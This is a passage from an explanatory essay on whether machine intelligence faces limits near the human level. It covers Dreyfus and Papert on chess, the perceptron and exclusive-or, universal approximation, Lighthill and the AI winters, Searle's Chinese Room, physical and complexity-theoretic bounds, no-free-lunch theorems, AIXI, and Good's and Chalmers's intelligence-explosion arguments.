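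He was right about the sentence. He had not written that computers would never be able to play chess. Elsewhere in the paper, he called the difficulty with finite games like chess "only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle work through every line of play.

But Dreyfus had also gone well beyond describing the programs of 1965. He argued that a heuristic program needs to judge things like danger, and that each such judgement depends on others. A programmer who kept refining the definitions would therefore end up with a loop, and the program's limits would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He concluded that in AI as a whole "the boundary is near". Papert asked what this could mean after MacHack. He argued that Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place if the program's play counted as a significant advance, and that otherwise the boundary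 might lie beyond the level most human players ever reach.

Dreyfus made a clearer mistake after the match. In his 1972 book he described himself as a rank amateur and wrote that Greenblatt's program seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, mostly by counting out moves, examining up to about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but a machine could win by playing differently.

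### The perceptron and exclusive-or

Some early researchers tried to simulate neurons instead of writing rules. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart write that the symbolic school took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, while the neural school took learning as its model and relied on statistics. The neural school's best-known product was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold after each mistake.

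In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such devices cannot do. The standard example is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single-layer perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it. Then four conditions must hold:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
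3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition means θ is not negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such weights exist, and more examples, longer training or a faster computer would not change that.

A second layer solves the problem. Let unit A output 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 0.5, which happens when at least one input is 1. Let unit B output 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1.5, which happens only when both are. The final unit takes the outputs of A and B and outputs 1 if A − B is greater than 0.5:

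| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of this was a surprise in 1969, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of similar units could compute any logical function of this kind. Minsky and Papert's harder theorems concerned perceptrons with a first layer of fixed detectors. For example, Minsky and Papert extended exclusive-or from two dots to any number, and proved that such a perceptron can determine whether an image contains an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector takes input from the whole image.

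Researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layer. Rosenblatt's rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right answer, but training examples don't include right answers for units in the middle of a network. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help much, though they presented this as a guess that needed research. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which starts from the error in the final output and works backwards to calculate how a small change in each weight would change that error. They used it to train networks that computed exclusive-or.

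The exclusive-or result is the model example of a proved limit of a method. The 1969 proof still holds, but it applies only to a precisely defined device and does not cover one that has been changed, even by adding two units. Many people nevertheless thought the book's conclusion applied to neural networks in general, and according to a leading textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, funding for them soon fell to almost nothing. The year before the book appeared, Papert had accused Dreyfus of much the same error, treating the failure of one algorithm as the failure of all.

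### What the theorems of 1989 guarantee

In 1989 several mathematicians, including George Cybenko and the team of Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published what we now call universal approximation theorems. In one common version, f is any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and ε is any permitted error, however small. Then there is a network with one hidden layer such that, for every input x in the region,

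|f(x) − Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε

Here σ is a smooth S-shaped curve that replaces the perceptron's sudden threshold. Each term in the sum is one hidden unit, with its own weights wᵢ and vᵢ and offset bᵢ.

With a single input, it is easy to see why this works. A steep S-curve is nearly a step up, and subtracting an identical curve shifted slightly to the right leaves a narrow bump. Enough bumps of the right heights, placed side by side like the bars of a bar chart, can match any continuous curve as closely as needed.

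So these networks can approximate any continuous function on such a region, whereas a single-layer perceptron cannot compute even exclusive-or. But the theorem does not specify how many hidden units a task needs, and the number may be far too large to build. Nor does it guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that a network which fits its examples will be right about new cases. A big enough lookup table could also approximate any such function, and nobody would expect it to learn much. The theorem does not bear on the halting problem, which concerns infinitely many programs, because it covers only bounded regions.

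### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Symbolic AI had a different weakness. In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that programs which did well on small puzzles failed on realistic problems largely because of a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each added element.

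Board games give a simple count. Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for draughts (checkers). Looking n moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, then means considering 30ⁿ or 7ⁿ sequences:

| Moves ahead | Draughts | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 900 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 729 million |
| 10 | 282 million | 590 trillion |

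A computer that examines a million move sequences a second would take under five minutes to search ten moves ahead in draughts and almost nineteen years in chess. A computer a thousand times faster would search only about two moves further in chess in the same time.

This argument is decisive against exhaustive search, but AI researchers already knew that. Newell had surveyed the problem for chess in 1955, and researchers intended heuristics to solve it. Lighthill's more damaging point was that heuristics had worked only in narrow areas, where programmers could supply detailed knowledge of each area.

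Better algorithms can also slow the explosion without losing accuracy. Alpha–beta pruning skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case, it cuts the 729 million sequences of a six-move chess search to about 54,000. The number still grows exponentially, but as if each position had five or six legal moves instead of 30. Complexity theory studies whether *every* algorithm for a problem must hit such an explosion. The explosion limits people as well as machines, as it did Kasparov and Deep Blue.

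### When the money went away

According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, the British government soon used Lighthill's report as the basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. The US government had already cancelled its funding for machine translation after an advisory committee reported in 1966 that there was no immediate prospect of a useful system. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its AI funding around 1973. People now call this period the first "AI winter", though historians disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, dates a boom from about 1975 and thinks the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

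Funding returned in the early 1980s, mostly for expert systems, which apply rules that programmers drew from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks this enthusiasm was mainly about useful, narrow products and had little to do with human-level AI.

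Senior researchers had seen a boom before, and at a panel in 1984 Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI Winter". Within a few years they did. In 1987 the market for computers designed for AI programs collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Many expert systems proved expensive to maintain, companies closed, and DARPA cut its AI spending again.

The forecasting argument's second premise, that spending is rising, can therefore stop being true. Governments and investors pay for results they expect, so after a few disappointing years they may withdraw money that might have produced better results. But a fall in spending is not evidence of an intrinsic limit. Neural networks lost nearly all their funding after 1969 because of a theorem about their simplest form. Money was also not always the field's greatest need. John McCarthy, another of its founders,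 said in 1977 that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, however well the program performs. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing, which he cannot read. The book tells him which Chinese characters to write in reply, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese.

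According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rule book and the slips of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand a word. This answer is not conclusive, because a person running such an elaborate program in his head might have a second mind that understood Chinese without the first knowing about it. Searle found that absurd, which does not refute it.

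The robot reply is closer to Dreyfus's concerns. In it, the computer sits inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that the symbol for "hamburger" has some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man inside would still follow his rules, without knowing that some of the symbols came from a camera or that others moved the robot's arms. Searle added that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough for a mind, because they also require a causal connection with the world.

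Searle's argument is about understanding. He assumed that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the argument cannot show that a machine would perform worse than a person. If the rule book also produced better proofs and medical diagnoses than any human expert, Searle could still deny that the room understood anything. Nor did he claim that machines are intrinsically unable to understand. He regarded the brain as a biological machine that thinks, and he accepted that people might build another thinking machine if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

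## Limits set by physics, complexity and learning theory, 1961–2007

Searle's argument takes no account of how fast the man in the room works, though he looks up every character by hand and might need years to answer a simple question. The theorems of Gödel and Turing likewise allow a machine unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. From the 1960s on, physicists and computer scientists worked out how much calculation a given amount of energy, matter, time or data could support. Several of the limits they found apply to every possible machine. The question for forecasting is whether any of them lies near human ability.

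### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off heat when it erases information. The minimum for one bit is

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

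Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit requires energy. The laws of physics never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else, usually as heat, the random motion of nearby molecules. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be worked out from the output, and the operation need not use any energy. An AND operation loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

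John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that this was wrong, because a computer could carry out any calculation using only operations that lose no information. Landauer's bound therefore applies only to erasing information. Lloyd adds that a real computer would still give off heat, because it makes errors and has to erase the wrong bits.

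The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, that is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This can be compared, with caution, to estimates of how much calculation the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known set of estimates in 2020. One of his methods starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith found this range plausible but did not rule out much higher figures, because nobody knows how much of a nerve cell's chemistry matters to thinking.

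The two numbers have different units. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, each many bits long, and a conventional chip uses hundreds or thousands of logic gates to do it. Most of those gates lose information, whereas a reversible design might lose almost none, so the number of bits erased per FLOP depends on the design. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, an assumption made only for illustration, 20 watts would power at most 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, 70 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

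A machine can also use more than 20 watts. Carlsmith thought the brain's work was unlikely to need more than 10²¹ FLOP a second. At the same conversion rate, a computer working at Landauer's limit could do that much on about 3 kilowatts, roughly what an electric kettle uses.

Present hardware is nowhere near this limit. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision FLOP a second, so each operation uses some 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy for a single bit. That speed is in the middle of Carlsmith's range, but nobody thinks that speed alone makes an H100 as capable as a person. Carlsmith's estimates are of the hardware a machine would need if it had the right software.

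### Maximum speed and memory

Even a computer that wasted no energy would have a maximum speed. In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed that matter of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, on which he had based the limit.

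Lloyd's own calculation uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. They proved that a physical system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change from one state to another, fully distinguishable one, where ħ is h divided by 2π. Each logical operation needs such a change, so a computer can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the maximum would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the work among parallel processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

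Nobody is going to build this machine. Its memory would look, in Lloyd's words, "like a thermonuclear explosion", and just removing its errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Even if one FLOP took a million such operations, its speed would be 10¹⁷ times the top of Carlsmith's range.

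The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a corresponding limit on memory. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The bound is very loose for anything except a black hole, which reaches it exactly. Lloyd estimated that his one-litre computer could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. If the brain keeps its memories in its synapses, with a few bits in each, it stores fewer than 10¹⁶ bits.

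The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange signals. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light is about 2.5 million times faster. The brain is far below what physics permits in energy, speed, memory and communication.

Intelligence might still have a ceiling that does not come from fundamental physics. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, suggested that limits can emerge from the complexity of a system. His example was Dunbar's number, a limit of between 100 and 250 stable relationships in a human social group, inferred from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, and little reason to think that the limit must be far above it.

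Walsh is right that ignorance here is a problem for both sides of the argument. But he identified no mechanism that would limit machine intelligence, and Dunbar's number, if it is real, depends on brain size, which engineers can exceed. He expected machines to pass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and was arguing against runaway growth after that.

### The travelling salesman

The combinatorial explosion that Lighthill pointed to is easy to see in the travelling salesman problem, in which someone has to visit n cities once each and return home by the shortest route. From a fixed starting city there are (n − 1)! orders in which to visit the rest, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Each loop has the same length in both directions, so the number of different routes is (n − 1)!/2:

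| Cities | Possible routes | Time to check them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 15 | 44 billion | 44 seconds |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 140 trillion years |

With 50 cities, even Lloyd's exploding laptop would need about 18,000 years, and that is if it checked one route with every operation.

This count does not prove that the problem is hard, although it is often taken as proof. Fifty names can also appear in an astronomical number of orders, but any computer can alphabetise them immediately without trying them all. The travelling salesman problem can also be solved without checking every route. One exact algorithm, published in 1962, takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 30 cities that is about a trillion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in around 16 minutes. The time still grows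 exponentially with the number of cities, and the main question is whether this is true of every possible algorithm.

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP because the route itself is the proof, and a computer can check it by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, as are thousands of others in scheduling, packing and design.

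Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This belief, written P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

Researchers also relied on a stronger guess, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of setting on/off switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the time needed to solve the worst cases grows exponentially with the number of switches. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms, found by their AI systems, that would refute it. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his published papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science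 Theory*.

Refuting the hypothesis would not make hard problems easy. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, published that December, illustrates this with the function 2^√n, which grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ but eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. The announced algorithms have different running times from this example, and experts were still examining them. Scott Aaronson (2026) was already treating the hypothesis as refuted in November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of the refutation, then raised it to 96% when both companies published proofs of a related conjecture in algebra. The best-known limits in complexity theory are therefore still conjectures. P ≠ NP is very well tested, but machines may have just refuted one of the others.

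### What hardness means for people and machines

Neither answer to the P versus NP question would limit machines to human-level ability. If P ≠ NP, people cannot reliably solve large NP-hard problems either, unless the brain uses some physical process that computers cannot simulate efficiently, and no one has shown that it does. If P = NP and somebody finds a practical algorithm, machines would gain enormously, while people working by hand would gain very little.

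NP-hardness also concerns finding exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case. Eurasia Review describes a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden, for which Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, so his was within a hundredth of one percent of the best possible, which would be close enough for a delivery company. Proving that his route was the shortest took until 20 May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

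For many problems, a fast algorithm is guaranteed to find an answer within a known margin of the best one. In 1976 Nicos Christofides published such an algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If no detour is shorter than going direct, the algorithm's route is at most 50% longer than the best one, and it is usually much closer than that.

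Walsh pointed out that the quality of heuristics is also limited, so even a superhuman machine would be unable to solve some classes of problem well. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. No fast method can guarantee more if P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, is true. In October, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had released a machine-made proof of this conjecture, including a version that software could check. He was fairly sure that it was a proof, although no human yet appeared to understand it. If the proof is correct and P ≠ NP, no machine could guarantee more than 87.8% with a fast method, but people have no better method, and machines run this one much faster.

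### No free lunch

A theorem David Wolpert published in 1996, one of several now called "no free lunch" theorems, seems to set a more basic limit on learning. Averaged over every possible way the world could be, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other, or better than tossing a coin. François Chollet cited the idea in his essay against an intelligence explosion as proof that general intelligence does not exist.

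A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose that a learner has studied some mushrooms and must now say whether three new ones are edible. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. Say the learner guesses yes, yes, no:

| Correct answers | Number the learner gets right |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2 |
| yes, yes, no | 3 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 |
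| no, yes, no | 2 |
| no, no, yes | 0 |
| no, no, no | 1 |

The total is 12, so the average over the eight rows is 1.5. Any other guesses would give the same average, because the correct answer for each mushroom is "yes" in four rows and "no" in the other four. The average doesn't depend on how many mushrooms the learner studied beforehand or how cleverly it reasoned about them.

The result depends on giving all eight rows equal weight, which assumes that the mushrooms already studied carry no information about the new ones. Under that assumption nobody could learn anything, and a human mycologist would also average 1.5.

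A world in which all labellings were equally likely would almost certainly look random. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 cases yes or no, but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ computer programs shorter than 980 bits. So fewer than one labelling in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the labelling itself. Nearly all the rest look like coin tosses, and they dominate the average over all labellings. The real world has many regularities, such as gravity and the fact that one death cap is about as poisonous as another. People predict unseen cases much better than chance, which they could not do if all labellings were equally likely.

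What the theorem does establish is that every learner needs assumptions. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, from 1984, shows how much a modest assumption can buy. Suppose the learner knows that the correct rule is one of N candidates, and picks any candidate that fits all the examples so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, its rule will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that it has seen at least

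m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, drawn at random from the same source as the new cases. With a million candidate rules, 369 examples are enough for 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. Better assumptions shrink N and so reduce the number of examples. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, observed that people often learn a new type of object from one or two examples, because they bring what they already know to the task, while the learning systems of the time might need millions. That was a weakness of those systems. The mathematics gives no reason to think that people have the best possible set of assumptions.

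### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. Roughly, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every environment μ in a set E. The terms mean the following:

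- An environment μ is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It might be a game of chess, a maze or a stock market.
- E contains every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen universal Turing machine.
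- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply here because environments with simple patterns are weighted much more heavily than patternless ones. An agent that looks for simple patterns therefore scores better on average than one that guesses.

Marcus Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. It works in a cycle:

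1. Consider every program that could be the environment and would have produced all the observations and rewards so far.
2. Give each of these programs a weight that halves with every bit of its length.
3. Calculate the expected future reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the weighted programs.
4. Take the first action of the best course, see what happens, and start again.

AIXI explores when exploring is likely to increase its reward, without being instructed to. A specialist can still outperform it in a particular environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, stresses that AIXI is optimal only on the weighted average over environments.

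No computer can run AIXI. Its first step would require determining which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so, and the halting problem rules out a general way to tell. Hutter also designed a computable version that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps. It takes about t × 2^l steps for each action, and a limit of just 100 bits allows about 10³⁰ programs. More practical approximations have learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

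AIXI has the highest possible intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure, and real machines can approach its score but never reach it. Nobody has calculated a human score on this measure, but it must be lower than AIXI's, because no physical system that a computer could simulate is AIXI.

Russell thinks an ideal that nobody can compute is the wrong target. Perfectly rational choice is already impossible in chess, which is far simpler than the world. He proposed "bounded optimality" instead, which means aiming for the program that performs best on a given machine in the environments that matter. At least one such program must exist, because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs. On this view, the limit on performance depends on the hardware, and a faster machine with more memory has a higher limit. Some researchers now interpret human mistakes as the result of a program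 well designed for the limits of the brain. Even if they are right, the brain would be close to the best that brains can do, which does not limit machines built from something else.

### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate a score from the formula exactly, because K(μ) is not computable. Legg and Veness write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes the formula hard to turn into a practical test. They estimated scores by testing agents on a random sample of short programs.

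The weights also fall steeply as environments become more complex. An environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that collects 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one gains about 0.113 from the two combined, while an agent that collects 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one gains only about 0.063. The first agent scores higher on these two environments, but most people would want to know more before calling it the more intelligent.

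The choice of universal Turing machine determines which environments count as simple. Switching machines adds at most the length of a fixed interpreter program to K(μ), but a 100-bit interpreter can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Theorists often treat the choice as unimportant because the added length is bounded, though Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a sufficiently bad choice makes AIXI behave very stupidly.

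Legg and Hutter justify preferring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The data alone do not show that the simplest hypothesis is true, and a decision-maker who assumes it is may do badly.

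Genewein and colleagues concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one. They also note that AIXI is missing from its own list of possible worlds, because every world on the list is computable and AIXI is not. In its original form, it therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world or correctly model a rival like itself.

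These objections weaken the formula as a definition of intelligence, but none is a reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

### What the known limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues also list the fundamental limits on superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The list includes the limits of physics, complexity and logic, and three others that depend on contact with the world:

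- Some experiments happen in real time. If researchers cannot simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, they have to wait and see what it does.
- Moving matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter that are logically possible may be physically impossible to build.
- Every observer has incomplete knowledge and instruments of finite precision, which limits both prediction and control.

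Weather forecasting may be the best example of a limit close to what people have already achieved. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they make a forecast useless, and meteorologists generally think that day-to-day weather is unpredictable beyond about two weeks. Their forecasts are already useful for up to around ten days. A superintelligence could improve on that, but probably not by much. It would take a great many tasks like this to keep machines from overtaking people in general.

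Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if we count whole organisations of AI systems. They are much less sure what such systems could do. Their main caution about the list of limits is that it rarely settles whether a particular feat is possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate and wildlife. Nobody can work out from Landauer's bound or P versus NP how many experiments a cure for ageing would take.

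## Reasons to expect machines to pass human ability, and the objections, from 1965

The limits that apply to every machine still allow machines far more capable than the human brain, but a forecaster also needs a reason to think that somebody will build them. The best-known reason comes from Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argued that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass everyone at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design even better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

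A machine that is better at design than people can't necessarily design something better than itself. But if people used all their skill to build it, the machine is the best they could make, and a better designer could improve on it. This works only if a better design exists. For the process to continue, the new machine must also be a better designer, and not just a better doctor or chess player.

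Good's argument also starts from a machine far more intelligent than people, so it needs to explain how to build one from a machine at the human level. He thought this step would be cheap. The computing pioneer Vivian Bowden had said that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had expected the main difficulty to be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that.

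Good had no evidence for these prices, but he did suggest reasons why people are not much cleverer than they are. Nerve cells may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and heads may be about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy. A computer can fill a building, so the limit on head size does not apply to it. But Good also wondered whether any brain above a certain size, real or artificial, would become impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries do.

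He described what a ceiling on machine intelligence would look like. Machines would retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on", meaning only more likely than not, that no such ceiling exists.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

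1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each line to exclude anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines would be a defeater. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, but that its arrival within thirty years would be surprising.

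He offers two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Someone could reject the first argument by denying that the brain is a machine or that anyone will ever manage to simulate it. The second may fail if human intelligence took enormous luck to evolve. Our existence is poor evidence of how much luck it took, because we would be here to ask only if evolution had succeeded.

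The extension premise matters most for forecasting, since AI+ is by definition above human level. It requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a perfect simulation of an average brain would have only average intelligence. Chalmers thinks machine learning is more promising, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Extension would fail if humans were already at or near the maximum possible intelligence, or if they were only intelligent enough to build their equals. Either would be quite a coincidence, though Chalmers does not claim to have ruled them out.

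Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine builds a successor δ times as intelligent as itself, the nth generation is δⁿ times as intelligent as the starting point. With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers regards the thesis as the most promising target for opponents, but it only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++.

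### Why the human level is not a natural stopping point

Much of the human brain's size and speed is set by conditions that don't limit intelligence in general. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, which our ancestors had to get from food. Signals travel along nerve fibres at a tiny fraction of the speed of light. Most of what people know is also lost when they die, so every child has to learn from the beginning.

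A computer has none of these constraints. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow as computing power increases, which the table compares with the human case:

| | People | Digital systems |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in information | Hours to read a book | Several books in seconds, for current LLMs |
| Speed of thought | Roughly fixed by the nerve cells | Rises with faster or additional processors |
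| Working memory | A few items at once | Grows with the hardware |
| Hardware | One brain for life | Can move to a better computer |
| Copying | Decades to train a new expert | A copy has everything the original has learned |
| Sharing experience | Mostly speech and writing | Identical systems can pool what they learn directly |

The last row may be the least familiar. If a thousand copies of a neural network practise different tasks, each copy's experience suggests small changes to the strengths of its connections. Surgeons cannot pool their experience this way, but developers can average the changes and apply the result to every copy, so that each benefits from the practice of all.

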